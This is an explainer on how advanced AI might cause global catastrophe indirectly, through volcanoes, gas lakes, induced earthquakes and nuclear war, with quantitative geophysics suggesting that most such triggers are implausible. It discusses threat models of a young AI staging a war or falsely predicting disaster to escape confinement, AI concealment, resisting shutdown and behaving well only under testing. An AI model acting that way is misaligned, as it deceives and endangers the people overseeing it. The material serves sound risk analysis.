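# Indirect routes from advanced AI to global catastrophe: volcanoes, climate, nuclear war, infrastructure and strategies no one has foreseen

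## What an indirect route to catastrophe is

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a disaster that harms the whole world. Software has no heat or explosive force, but there are at least two ways an AI might cause a disaster on the scale of a supereruption (a volcanic eruption of the largest class) or a nuclear war. It might design or operate weapons, such as an engineered virus or a swarm of drones. Or it might set off or steer something that can already do the damage, in which case it would not need a weapon of its own. For example, volcanoes hold hot rock and gas under pressure, some states keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, and whole regions depend on power grids that can fail.

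In an *indirect route* to catastrophe, the AI supplies the trigger or the decision, and the destructive power comes from another system, which may be geological, climatic, military or technical. A *trigger* is a small action that releases energy or conflict already stored in a system. The definition includes conflict because two hostile states on high alert have their forces in place before the trigger.

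The line between direct and indirect routes is slightly blurred. An engineered virus is a direct route, but it also lets a small act have an enormous effect, because it multiplies without further help. The difference is that somebody has to make the virus first, whereas volcanoes and nuclear missiles exist whether or not anyone builds an AI.

The outcomes also need separate names. A *global catastrophe* seriously harms human civilisation worldwide, though most people may survive it. *Extinction* means that no humans remain. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild. Some writers define this last category by moral weight instead. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, includes risks that matter morally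 at least about as much as extinction. Public debate tends to mix these outcomes together, so two people who both put the chance of "doom" at 10% may be forecasting different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, pointed out that some people who give such estimates mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

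Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Extinction from AI*, a page by the campaign group ControlAI, defines it more strictly, as systems that can outperform any person, company or nation at any task. The page also reprints a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of the biggest AI companies, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An indirect route could combine two of these risks, with AI causing a catastrophe through nuclear war.

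Some indirect routes don't require superintelligence. For example, faulty software in a missile-warning centre might be enough to start a war. Scenarios in which an AI triggers a volcanic eruption usually assume a superintelligence, and sometimes also that its winning strategy would be one no human could foresee.

### From action to catastrophe in five steps

An avalanche is a familiar example. Over a winter, wind and snowfall build a dense slab of snow on top of a weak layer. The weight of a skier crossing the slope collapses a small patch of the weak layer, a crack spreads sideways from there, and the slab slides.

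As a rough illustration, an 80-kilogram skier who drops half a metre in a turn delivers about 400 joules. A slab of snow 50 metres square and half a metre thick, at 200 kilograms per cubic metre, weighs 250 tonnes. If it falls 200 metres, the fall itself releases roughly 490 million joules, over a million times the energy the skier supplied.

For an AI to cause a catastrophe in this way, five things have to happen:

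1. An AI system acts. It issues a command, sends a message, makes a forecast or gives advice.
2. The action reaches a lever, meaning something that can move the physical or political world: the control software of a machine, say, or an official who trusts the forecast.
3. The lever acts on a system that amplifies the push, because the system already holds energy or conflict, or because its parts bring one another down.
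4. The damage becomes worldwide.
5. People fail to stop it or to recover from it.

The avalanche completes the first three steps but stops at the valley floor. Rescuers dig people out and the village rebuilds. Many real triggers are also amplified, but the damage stays local.

The example also shows what intelligence could contribute. A cleverer skier can find the weakest slope on the worst day but can't add snow to it. Similarly, a more capable AI would presumably be better at finding an action and getting it to a lever, and its search might turn up an unstable system that nobody had noticed. The energy available at the third step would still depend on the volcano or the arsenal. (A patient AI might create the instability itself, for instance by souring relations between two states over several years, but that is slow and gives people more chances to notice.) Much of the disagreement about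 indirect routes is about how much weight to give the AI's ability to search and how much to give the instability already present in the world.

Evidence for one step does not establish the others. If a language model writes a convincing forged military order in a test, the result is evidence about the first step and perhaps the second, but not about whether officers would obey the order or how far any resulting war would spread.

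### Who or what starts it

The same chain of events can begin in different ways. For example, a person who wants a war might use AI to fabricate a warning of nuclear attack. An AI might produce the false warning itself because a war would serve a goal that its developers never intended it to have. Or the warning software might misread its sensors by accident. Side effects also count as accidents, because the harm is a by-product of the system doing the job that people gave it.

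A system has "a goal of its own" if it chooses actions according to how well they advance some objective, whether or not it is conscious or feels hatred.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses a similar division but adds a fourth cause, an AI race, to malicious use, rogue AIs and organisational accidents. In a race, competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. For indirect routes, a race is perhaps better understood as something that makes the other three causes more likely, for example because competition can put poorly tested software into the warning centre.

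The cause matters because it determines which safeguards could work. Restricting who can use a model can hinder a malicious user but won't prevent a sensor fault. Better testing should catch more faults, though it may miss a system that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards.

The causes also require different things from the AI. A malicious user can do harm with an obedient system that has no plans of its own. An AI that pursued its own goal against human opposition would need much more. Axios listed long-term planning without human help, concealment, access to real-world systems and resistance to shutdown. It also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That judgement may not hold for long, since the same article mentioned recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

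### Where the idea came from

The idea of using a small push to release a large natural force is older than worry about AI. According to The Conversation's *The strange military origins of environmentalism*, after a massive earthquake struck Chile in 1960, military thinkers at NATO imagined using hydrogen bombs to trigger larger geophysical events.

MacDonald (1968), a geophysicist on President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, gave a fuller statement in *How To Wreck The Environment*. He argued that the key to "geophysical warfare" was to find instabilities, where nature has stored far more energy than usual and a small addition would release it. Force alone would not work because weather systems involve too much energy. He estimated the energy of a single tornado funnel at about 50 kilotons, that of a thunderstorm tower at ten times as much, and the energy that a moderate Atlantic hurricane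 may draw from the sea at more than 1,000 megatons. He also thought that nature's irregularity would hide such attacks, so a country might suffer years of drought without learning that a rival had caused it.

MacDonald also identified cases where no trigger exists. He estimated that a 100-megaton bomb would shift the Earth's axis by less than one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) at most, because the Earth's equatorial bulge steadies it. Senator Estes Kefauver, a vice-presidential candidate in 1956, had reported that a hydrogen bomb could tip the axis by ten degrees. The spinning Earth holds a vast amount of energy, but the bomb would release none of it. Melting an ice sheet by darkening its surface would take brute force rather than a trigger, because a coating one micron thick over a square 1,000 kilometres on a side would weigh a million tons or more.

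Fifty years later, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, collected several dozen scenarios in which AI causes extinction or the end of civilisation and arranged them in a grid. One axis is the AI's level of power, which they expected to grow with time. The other is the source of the harmful act, from human error and terrorism through faulty or misaligned AI to conflicts among many agents. This second axis is meant to show where prevention should aim. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that the causes are less tidy than the grid makes them look, since real accidents, such as Chernobyl, usually combine errors at several levels, from regulators down to operators.

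At the bottom of the power scale is *narrow AI*, which is strong in one domain and depends on people. In 2018 that meant programs that played games or drove cars. The classification has two main indirect routes at this level:

- A computer virus with some AI in it spreads through infrastructure such as power generation, transport and food production. Many facilities also turn dangerous when maintenance stops, including nuclear plants, stores of spent fuel and dams. Turchin and Denkenberger did not expect extinction from a virus that affected only one domain. For that, they thought, there would have to be many viruses at once, or a single one that could reach almost every computer.
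- Automation fails in the control of nuclear weapons. An early-warning alert leaves minutes for a decision, and computer mistakes had been a main cause of past near misses, which quick human intervention had stopped. A planning system might also settle on a pre-emptive strike or on blackmail as the way to "win".

*Young AI* comes next. It is more capable than most humans but short of superintelligence, is already improving itself, and is at risk of shutdown. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that around 100 teams would arrive at general AI within two years of one another, or about one every seven days. A system with a week's lead has no time for elegant plans and would probably choose crude ones, such as provoking a nuclear war to stop the rival projects. A system still in confinement might stage a war, or just falsely predict a disaster, so that its operators release it to help them. This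 argument for haste depends heavily on the guess of 100 teams. If the first system had a lead of a year, most of the pressure to use crude methods would disappear.

An AI could also cause a catastrophe indirectly through the advice it gives. Turchin and Denkenberger recall a 1963 example by the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which people ask a machine to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only in combination.

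*Mature AI*, the highest level on the scale, has already taken control of the Earth. It has plenty of power of its own, so few of the routes at this level rely on borrowed power. The danger shifts towards the side effects of its projects, such as a structure around the Sun that leaves the Earth in shade.

The classification doesn't include triggering a volcano or earthquake. Little can be concluded from this, because its authors expected to have missed some of the most serious scenarios and deliberately withheld others that might give terrorists ideas. Its timetable is dated, since it relied on a survey that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061. The classification is now mostly useful as a record of what two researchers in the field had thought of by 2018.

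### What each outcome would take to show

The easiest claim to support is that a route could lead to a severe disaster from which civilisation recovers. It requires showing that the damage would cross borders and spread faster than people could contain it. Past wars, eruptions and blackouts provide at least some measurements.

A collapse is permanent only if the survivors could never rebuild with the knowledge and tools they had left. Long hardship is not enough, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which sorts the ways in which humans might lose control of AI, gives a nuclear winter with a prolonged agricultural collapse as an example of an existential catastrophe. Nuclear winter is the cooling that smoke from burning cities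 might cause. Because the smoke would eventually clear, the label fits only if the years of hunger destroy something that later generations cannot restore.

To cause extinction, the harm has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands and people who depend little on electricity or trade. A catastrophe that killed billions would still fall short. The permanent loss of every power grid would be an immense disaster, but it would not explain how farmers who never had electricity would die. A scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the possibility that there are not many ways to do it.

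## Whether a volcanic eruption could be set off on purpose

A supereruption could harm the whole world within a year, and the energy for it is already in the ground. A large volcano is comparable to the loaded avalanche slope, on a much bigger scale, only if it is in a state where a small push would release that energy and somebody could deliver the push.

### How an eruption starts

Magma is molten rock underground, along with the crystals and gas it carries. Under a large volcano, most of it is a *mush*, a mass of packed crystals with melt (the liquid part) in the gaps. While the crystals support one another, the mush behaves roughly like a weak solid. If the share of melt rises far enough, the crystals separate and the magma can flow. Magma above this threshold is called *eruptible magma*. Maguire, Schmandt and colleagues, in *Magma accumulation at depths of prior rhyolite storage beneath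 Yellowstone Caldera* (2022), cite estimates of the threshold that range from about 35% to about 50% melt.

Eruptible magma still needs enough pressure to break out. Fresh magma rising from below adds volume to the chamber. Water and carbon dioxide also come out of solution as bubbles, which take up more room than the dissolved gas did. In the simplest model, which appears in *Forecasting magma-chamber rupture at Santorini volcano, Greece*, the roof of the chamber cracks when

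pₗ + pₑ = σ₃ + T₀

Here pₗ is the pressure from the weight of the rock above, pₑ is the magma's excess pressure, σ₃ is the smallest compressive stress in the rock at the chamber's edge, and T₀ is the rock's tensile strength, the pull it can take before it tears. If σ₃ equals pₗ, the condition reduces to pₑ = T₀. Typical tensile strengths are 0.5 to 6 megapascals (MPa), most often 3 to 4. One megapascal is about ten times atmospheric pressure.

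Modellers often use a higher figure, 10 to 40 MPa, for the pressure that starts a *dyke*, the crack that carries magma towards the surface. *Triggering of eruptions at Axial Seamount, Juan de Fuca Ridge* describes a wide debate about that figure, partly because some volcanoes leak gas and may never build up that much pressure.

Even a cracked roof does not guarantee a large eruption. *Size distributions of fractures, dykes, and eruptions on Etna, Italy* uses a formula that links the volume of magma leaving a fully molten chamber (V) to the volume of the chamber (C):

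V = C × pₑ × (βr + βm)

The two β terms are the compressibilities of the rock and the magma, which for Etna's basalt add up to about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pascal. With an excess pressure of 4 MPa, the chamber pushes out only about 0.06% of its contents before that pressure is gone. At that rate, an eruption of 1,000 cubic kilometres would need an implausibly large chamber of 1.6 million cubic kilometres. The largest eruptions therefore depend on other things, mainly gas that keeps expanding as the pressure falls and a roof that sinks into the chamber and squeezes out the rest of the magma, neither of which a trigger supplies.

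Campi Flegrei, a restless volcano beside Naples, may be an example of high pressure without an eruption. *Scenario-based forecast of the evolution of 75 years of unrest* (2026) calculates that ten years of incoming magma have produced pressure greater than the crust's tensile strength. But the modelled reservoir holds only 0.1 to 0.23 cubic kilometres, and even at high pressure, a reservoir can be too small, or its magma too stiff, to feed an eruption.

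Very large reservoirs have a different problem. They usually take more than 10,000 years to grow, and over that time they heat the surrounding crust until it yields slowly instead of cracking. A bigger reservoir also needs magma to arrive proportionally faster for the pressure to reach breaking point. Some therefore grow past 500 cubic kilometres without erupting, according to *Volatile resorption expedites eruption onset in large silicic systems* (2026), which describes the conditions for the largest class of caldera-forming eruptions as "extraordinary". (A *caldera* is the basin left when the ground falls into an emptied chamber.)

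### How much of Yellowstone could erupt

Yellowstone, in the western United States, is the volcano people name most often in these scenarios, and geophysicists have studied it closely. It has had three caldera-forming eruptions in the past 2.1 million years, the last about 640,000 years ago. Its most recent lava flow was about 70,000 years ago.

Maguire and colleagues mapped the reservoir with seismic waves, which travel more slowly through rock that contains melt. They combined over 20 years of recordings and found the slowest rock between 3 and 8 kilometres down, at about the depth that fed earlier eruptions. Their best estimate was 16 to 20% melt, higher than most earlier seismic studies had suggested but well below the threshold for eruption. They estimated the total volume of melt at more than 1,600 cubic kilometres, but it was spread too thinly among the crystals to erupt.

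In *The progression of basaltic–rhyolitic melt storage at Yellowstone Caldera*, Bennington, Schultz and colleagues (2025) used a different method, magnetotellurics, which measures how well the ground conducts electricity. Melt conducts much better than solid rock. They found separate reservoirs of rhyolite, the sticky, silica-rich magma behind Yellowstone's explosive eruptions, and concluded that none of them could erupt at present. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the largest could hold 388 to 489 cubic kilometres of melt, about as much as the smallest of Yellowstone's three caldera-forming eruptions released. Every reservoir was less than 20% melt, and the researchers thought an eruption would need at least 40%. In a column for the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory, Bennington (2025) wrote that the magma probably couldn't erupt even as a lava flow.

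Gas also matters, and Yellowstone seems to be releasing it. Another team found a sharply defined, gas-rich cap on the reservoir 3.8 kilometres down, and *Inside Yellowstone’s Fiery Heart* (2025), a report from the Texas computing centre TACC, describes the reservoir as actively releasing gas. About 86% of the top of the reservoir is solid rock, according to Discover's *Yellowstone’s Magma Reservoir Reveals Insights Into Future Volcanic Activity*. The other 14% is pore space that holds melt, liquid and gas.

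Most large systems probably spend most of their lives in this condition. Maguire and colleagues describe an emerging view in which a mush can last 100,000 years or longer, while the melt-rich zones that feed eruptions probably last less than 5,000. If that is right, an attacker who picked a large volcano at random would nearly always pick one that could not erupt on a large scale, however strong the trigger.

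Features smaller than about 15 kilometres may not show up well in the seismic study, so Maguire and colleagues could not rule out melt-rich bodies of several hundred cubic kilometres. Those could feed lava flows like the ones Yellowstone produced between 170,000 and 70,000 years ago, each of about 5 to 50 cubic kilometres. The seismic and electrical results agree, which makes a hidden body of melt less likely but doesn't exclude one.

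### What happened when people interfered with volcanoes

*The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani, 2023) collects cases in which people altered a volcano or an eruption, on purpose or by accident. The closest thing to a test of deliberate triggering is accidental drilling into magma, which geothermal companies have done at Puna in Hawaii, Krafla in Iceland and Menengai in Kenya. In five such incidents the crews lost drill bits or had to use other holes, but no eruption followed. The incident that came nearest to an eruption was in Hawaii in 2005, when magma rose eight metres up the well.

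A borehole is tiny compared with a magma reservoir, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) expects that minerals crystallising from the hot fluids at that depth would quickly seal any hole. Cassidy and colleagues cite early modelling in which drilling was unlikely to start an eruption, especially in silica-rich magma. Other modelling suggested that rapid cooling through large-scale geothermal production might start one, because cooling can force gas out of solution.

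Cassidy and colleagues warn that the five cases are probably far from representative. The drillers hit magma because surveys had missed it, and the bodies that surveys miss tend to be small. The cases are therefore weak evidence about a large reservoir with plenty of melt and high pressure, where they think a small disturbance might be enough to set off an eruption. They also point out a tension in the USGS's public answers. The USGS says that drilling would have little effect on Yellowstone, but also that if there were significant eruptible magma, drilling to relieve the pressure could make an eruption more likely. The two answers are consistent only because Yellowstone has so little eruptible magma now.

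Other attempts dealt with what comes out of a volcano, not the magma chamber. In 1919, an eruption of Kelud, in Indonesia, threw out the volcano's crater lake and caused mudflows that killed over 5,000 people. Engineers then dug tunnels to drain the lake. When Kelud erupted in 1951, the lake held 90% less water and the mudflows were smaller. But that eruption blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater, the lake refilled, and mudflows killed 300 people in 1966.

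American aircraft bombed lava flows in Hawaii. Cassidy and colleagues found limited evidence that the bombing helped, and it nearly endangered the water supply of the town of Hilo. On the Icelandic island of Heimaey in 1973, crews cooled the front of a lava flow with seawater. They protected buildings and the port, but pressure built up behind the hardened front and lava broke out elsewhere. People struggled to predict the effects of these interventions even though they could see the lava.

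It can also be hard to tell whether people caused an eruption. Some people blamed geothermal work for the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines. Scientists still dispute whether drilling or an earthquake started Lusi, a mud volcano in Indonesia. Volcanoes erupt often and geothermal drilling is spreading, so more eruptions will coincide with drilling. A state that suspected sabotage might never be able to confirm it or rule it out.

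The military idea is older than the NATO speculation of 1960. In 1942 somebody proposed dropping bombs into Japanese craters to convince people that their gods were angry. The idea reached President Roosevelt, but nobody took it seriously. In *Popular Science* in 1944, Harold Whitnall, a geology professor, suggested bombing Japan's volcanoes, including Mount Fuji. He thought a bomb might unplug a volcano and let the pressure drop. In the British Parliament, Reginald Purbrick promoted an attack on Vesuvius. Some bombs apparently fell on Vesuvius by accident in the first raid on Naples in 1940.

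Cassidy and colleagues conclude that using a volcano as a weapon would be a war crime under modern rules. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and other treaties protect civilians from indiscriminate attacks. These rules would probably deter some governments, but would presumably matter less to a terrorist or an AI pursuing its own goal.

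### Lakes full of gas

A deliberate trigger is more plausible at a few volcanic lakes, where carbon dioxide or methane collects in the deep water and the weight of the water above keeps it dissolved. If something lifts part of that deep water, the pressure on it falls, bubbles form, and the bubbles drag up more water in what is called a *limnic eruption*. The released carbon dioxide is heavier than air, so it flows downhill and suffocates people and animals. A limnic eruption at Lake Nyos, in Cameroon, killed 1,700 people and 3,000 livestock in 1986.

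Engineers used the same process to make Nyos safe. Once water starts rising through a pipe, the bubbles keep it flowing without a pump. A team first demonstrated this with a garden hose, then installed more and wider pipes, and by 2018 had fully degassed Nyos and a nearby lake, Monoun. Uncontrolled siphoning might have overturned the whole lake, but methane extraction at Lake Kivu in the 1960s had not caused an eruption, which gave the engineers some reassurance.

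Kivu, between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is far larger than Nyos, and around two million people live near its shores. Companies extract methane from the lake, and the gas could be worth 42 billion dollars over 50 years. Cassidy and colleagues report worries that the way operators return the deep water to the lake could disturb its layers and release gas on a massive scale. Like Yellowstone, Kivu has a large store of energy, but unlike Yellowstone it also has a process that could sustain itself once it began and industrial equipment already inside the system.

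An eruption at Lake Kivu would also be hard to set off. The dense bottom water resists mixing, the operators monitor the lake, and in 2002 lava from the volcano Nyiragongo flowed into it without causing an eruption. A release could be one of the worst disasters in African history, and negligence seems a more likely cause than a clever plan. But the cloud would stay in the region, so a release could complete the first three steps of an indirect route without reaching the fourth, which requires worldwide damage.

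### A nuclear test beside a volcano

A large bomb would push much harder than a drill. Baekdusan, also called Paektu or Changbaishan, is a volcano on the border between China and North Korea, about 116 kilometres from North Korea's nuclear test site. In about 946 it produced one of the largest explosive eruptions in human history. In *Prediction of ground motion and dynamic stress change in Baekdusan (Changbaishan) volcano*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2016) asked what a much larger underground test would do to it.

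They started with recordings of North Korea's real tests and scaled them up. To check the method, they used the 2009 test to predict the shaking from the 2013 test, and the match was good. They then worked out how shaking fades with distance from the records of 55 earthquakes. For a hypothetical test of magnitude 7.0, the ground at the volcano would move at up to 0.0069 metres per second. The stress in a passing wave is roughly the stiffness of the rock multiplied by this speed and divided by the speed of the wave:

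34.95 × 10⁹ pascals × 0.0069 m/s ÷ 3,580 m/s ≈ 67,000 pascals

This is 0.067 MPa at the surface. A computer model of a spherical magma chamber three kilometres in radius gave a higher peak stress inside the chamber, about 0.12 MPa, while the pressure change mostly stayed below 0.08 MPa.

The roof of a magma chamber commonly needs 3 to 4 MPa of excess pressure to crack, which is 25 to 33 times the peak stress from the test. Even the weakest rocks, which crack at 0.5 MPa, could withstand four times the test's peak stress. So the test could crack the roof only if the magma had already built up roughly 96 or 97% of the pressure needed, and the extra stress would last for seconds. If the right threshold is 10 MPa, the magma would need to have built up an even larger share of the pressure beforehand.

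Hong and colleagues were more worried than this comparison suggests, because shaking might make bubbles form in the magma as well as crack the roof directly. Bubble formation usually takes dozens of megapascals, but in magma full of tiny crystals it may begin below 1 MPa. Their study therefore ends with concern about this kind of magma, but it doesn't show that Baekdusan contains enough of it, or that the bubbles would keep growing after the waves had passed.

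North Korea has since provided a partial test. In September 2017 it set off a bomb of about 100 kilotons, which Chinese seismologists recorded at magnitude 6.3, and Fortune (2018) reported that part of the mountain above it collapsed. Baekdusan did not erupt. A few months earlier, *Debunking the Volcanic Panic* (2017), published by 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, had complained that frightening reports about the volcano were spreading without enough scientific scrutiny. The lack of an eruption after one smaller explosion is weak evidence about what a magnitude 7.0 explosion would do, but it is consistent with the calculation.

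### What earthquakes show

Earthquakes provide better evidence that shaking can start an eruption, since they are larger than any bomb test and records of them go back centuries. Charles Darwin suggested a link after he saw volcanoes become more active following the Chilean earthquake of 1835. According to *Volcanic eruptions are triggered in static dilatational strain fields* (2021), eruptions in global records since the sixteenth century cluster within a few days and several hundred kilometres of large earthquakes. Recent records also suggest that the effect can continue for years. In the best-known case, Mount Fuji erupted 49 days after an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in 1707.

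An earthquake can affect a volcano in two ways. It permanently shifts the crust (static stress), which may squeeze a magma chamber or stretch the rock around it so that bubbles grow and cracks open. It also sends out waves that briefly shake the magma (dynamic stress). *A review framework of how earthquakes trigger volcanic eruptions* (2021) explains that the two stresses are similar in size near the source, but that static stress is negligible far away. A bomb 116 kilometres from a volcano would therefore have to trigger an eruption almost entirely through dynamic stress.

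*Increment in the volcanic unrest and number of eruptions* says the usual answer to whether an earthquake caused a particular eruption is "maybe", because the observations are seldom good enough. Fuji, for example, erupted after the earthquake of 1707 but not after the magnitude 9 earthquake off Tōhoku in 2011, and nobody can say for sure which difference in the volcano mattered.

Still, Hong and colleagues note that passing seismic waves with stresses of only 0.01 to 1 MPa can trigger distant earthquakes, and the stress from their hypothetical bomb falls within that range. The most reasonable reading is that shaking can hasten an eruption at a volcano that was already close to erupting. To use this effect, an AI would need to find such a volcano and then cause a very large earthquake near it, which would itself be hard.

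### How often the largest eruptions happen, and how bad they are

Volcanologists rank eruptions by magnitude, a logarithmic scale of the mass ejected. A magnitude 8 eruption, or supereruption, ejects at least a trillion tonnes, and a magnitude 7 eruption ejects at least a tenth of that. Tambora, in Indonesia, reached magnitude 7 in 1815. The last known magnitude 8 eruption was at Taupō, in New Zealand, about 25,500 years ago.

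Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a supereruption happens about once every 17,000 years, with a range of roughly 5,000 to 48,000. (Cassidy and colleagues give the 17,000-year figure for "Tambora-sized" eruptions, but this looks like a slip.) Magnitude 7 eruptions are much more common. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Cassidy and Mani used ice-core records to estimate the chance of one this century at about one in six.

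The worldwide damage comes mostly from sulphur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere, where it turns into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight for a few years. Pinatubo, a smaller eruption than Tambora, cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. After Tambora, harvests failed in parts of Europe and North America in 1816, the "year without a summer". Climate model estimates of the cooling after a supereruption range from little more than one degree to nearly ten. Much depends on how large the droplets grow, because larger ones reflect less light for their weight and fall out sooner. Some scientists once thought that the eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have since found sites in southern Africa where people lived through it.

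In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If supereruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one in a given century is about 0.6%, so Ord's estimate implies that roughly one in sixty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Humans have survived several supereruptions, and the sulfate droplets that block sunlight clear within years, which may be why the share is so low for an event that could starve a large part of the world.

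Cassidy and Mani argue that governments neglect the danger and that spending billions of dollars a year on preparation would make sense. With Sandberg, they write that a large eruption would threaten billions of lives and could easily cost tens of trillions of dollars. They also worry about smaller eruptions that cut infrastructure, transport or trade on which many countries rely. This is compatible with Ord's number, because they are mostly describing a global catastrophe that people could recover from. The disagreement is about how fragile modern society is, and Cassidy and colleagues admit that nobody knows what a large eruption would do to it. A deliberately triggered magnitude 7 eruption could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but extinction looks unlikely even from a magnitude 8.

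### What better intelligence could add

An advanced AI could help an attacker most by finding a volcano that is already close to erupting. Researchers are already developing some of the tools. Origo's *Veszélyben a világ?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that researchers used AI to find more than 86,000 hidden earthquakes at Yellowstone between 2008 and 2022, ten times the earlier count. People's Daily's *Scientists unearth how supervolcanoes form, evolve* reports that another team modelled how magma forms beneath Yellowstone, and that one of its members said such models might eventually forecast volcanic activity much as meteorologists forecast the weather. There is much to improve, since volcanologists do not currently know which volcanoes are capable of the largest eruptions.

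Better analysis needs better data, however, which someone has to collect. The electrical survey of Yellowstone required more than 100 measurement stations, and one of the researchers told Eos that the permits alone took about two years. An AI could learn more from existing records, but it can't infer the exact pressure in a chamber that no instrument has measured well. Even with excellent instruments, chaotic processes may limit forecasts.

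There may also be no suitable volcano. Even if a trigger could bring an eruption forward by up to a hundred years, a generous assumption, it could cause a supereruption only if some volcano was already going to produce one within the century. The chance of that is about 0.6%, compared with about one in six for a magnitude 7 eruption. These figures could be too low, because some magma reservoirs probably come close to erupting but then cool and solidify, and a trigger might make a few of those erupt.

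If the search succeeded, the AI would still need a way to deliver the push. If it found only mush, a push would not be enough, because turning mush into eruptible magma takes more heat than any drilling rig or bomb supplies. Maguire and colleagues expect that any natural change large enough to start gathering Yellowstone's magma would probably be obvious from existing monitoring. An attacker's preparations would also be hard to hide. Cassidy and colleagues see little danger in publishing research on altering volcanoes, because most interventions are visible and expensive, and a lack of information is not what prevents them.

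## Earthquakes, tsunamis and asteroids

A fault under strain can resemble the loaded avalanche slope more closely than most volcanoes do. The Earth's plates push against each other for centuries while friction holds the two sides of the fault in place. The rock bends and stores energy until the fault slips. People have accidentally set off many earthquakes, so the evidence about what triggers them is much better than for eruptions.

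### How injected fluid causes earthquakes

Companies pump fluid underground to crack shale for oil and gas, to get rid of wastewater, and to open up hot rock for geothermal energy. If the fluid reaches a fault, its pressure pushes the two sides apart and weakens the friction between them. The fault slips when

τ > μ × (σ − p)

Here τ is the stress pushing the two sides past each other, σ is the stress clamping them together, p is the fluid pressure, and μ is the coefficient of friction, about 0.6 for most rock. Pumping raises p, so the fault can slip even if τ doesn't increase.

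Li, Elsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Constraining maximum event magnitude during injection-triggered seismicity*, reproduced in the laboratory how a fault closer to failing needs a smaller trigger to slip. They clamped pieces of rock together at 3 MPa, loaded the joint to a chosen share of its peak strength, and pumped in water. A joint loaded to 61% of its strength first slipped at a fluid pressure of 0.8 MPa, and one loaded to 80% slipped at 0.5 MPa.

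Seismologists measure the size of an earthquake by its *seismic moment*, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area that slips and the average distance it slips. Area times distance is a volume, which makes it natural to compare the slip with the volume of fluid that went in. McGarr (2014), in *Maximum magnitude earthquakes induced by fluid injection*, derived a simple limit on the largest earthquake:

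M₀ = G × ΔV

M₀ is the seismic moment in newton-metres, G is the stiffness of the rock, and ΔV is the injected volume. McGarr assumed that the rock is brittle and full of water, that the earthquakes stay within the region the fluid has weakened, and that they follow the usual pattern of about ten times as many earthquakes for each one-unit drop in magnitude. He warned against treating the result as an absolute physical limit.

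A second formula converts the moment to a magnitude:

M = ⅔ × (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

With a stiffness of 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals, a million cubic metres of fluid gives a maximum moment of 3 × 10¹⁶ newton-metres, or about magnitude 4.9. According to McGarr's *Is Maximum Magnitude (Mmax) different for induced seismicity?*, companies injected 629,000 cubic metres next to a fault near Guy, Arkansas. The formula gives a limit of about magnitude 4.8 for that volume, and the largest earthquake, in 2011, was magnitude 4.7.

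Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so each whole step up takes about 32 times as much fluid. A magnitude 9 earthquake has a moment of about 4 × 10²² newton-metres. Dividing that by the stiffness of the rock gives the volume of fluid needed, 1.3 × 10¹² cubic metres, or about 1,300 cubic kilometres. A big wastewater well may take 10 million cubic metres over its lifetime, so an attacker would need about 130,000 such wells.

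The earthquakes are often much smaller than the limit, because much of the rock deforms without shaking. *The Maximum Magnitude of Natural and Induced Earthquakes* (Bommer and Verdon, 2024) gives the example of the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. By 2023, gas extraction there had changed the volume underground by an estimated 340 million cubic metres, enough for a magnitude 6.5 earthquake under McGarr's relation, but the largest earthquake was magnitude 3.5.

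### The objection from Pohang

In November 2017 an earthquake of about magnitude 5.4 struck Pohang, a South Korean city of around 500,000 people with a geothermal project on its outskirts. It injured dozens and forced more than 1,700 people into emergency housing, according to Stanford News' *Lessons from Pohang*. The operator had apparently tried hard to avoid causing an earthquake. It spread its water injections over about 600 days, alternated between two boreholes, and let some of the water flow back out.

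Li and colleagues put the injected volume at roughly 10,000 cubic metres. For that volume, McGarr's relation gives a maximum seismic moment of 3 × 10¹⁴ newton-metres, or about magnitude 3.6. The actual moment was about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ newton-metres, nearly 600 times as large.

Their explanation is that McGarr's relation assumes a fault halfway through its stress cycle. They replaced this assumption with a variable, c, which is 0 when the fault has just released its stress and 1 when it is about to slip:

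M₀ = G × ΔV ÷ [2 × (1 − c)]

If c is 0.5, the formula reduces to McGarr's relation. If c is 0.999, the limit is 500 times higher, which roughly matches the Pohang earthquake. That value would mean the fault was only a thousandth of a stress cycle from slipping by itself. But Li and colleagues inferred it from the size of the earthquake, so the formula gives no way to recognise such a fault in advance.

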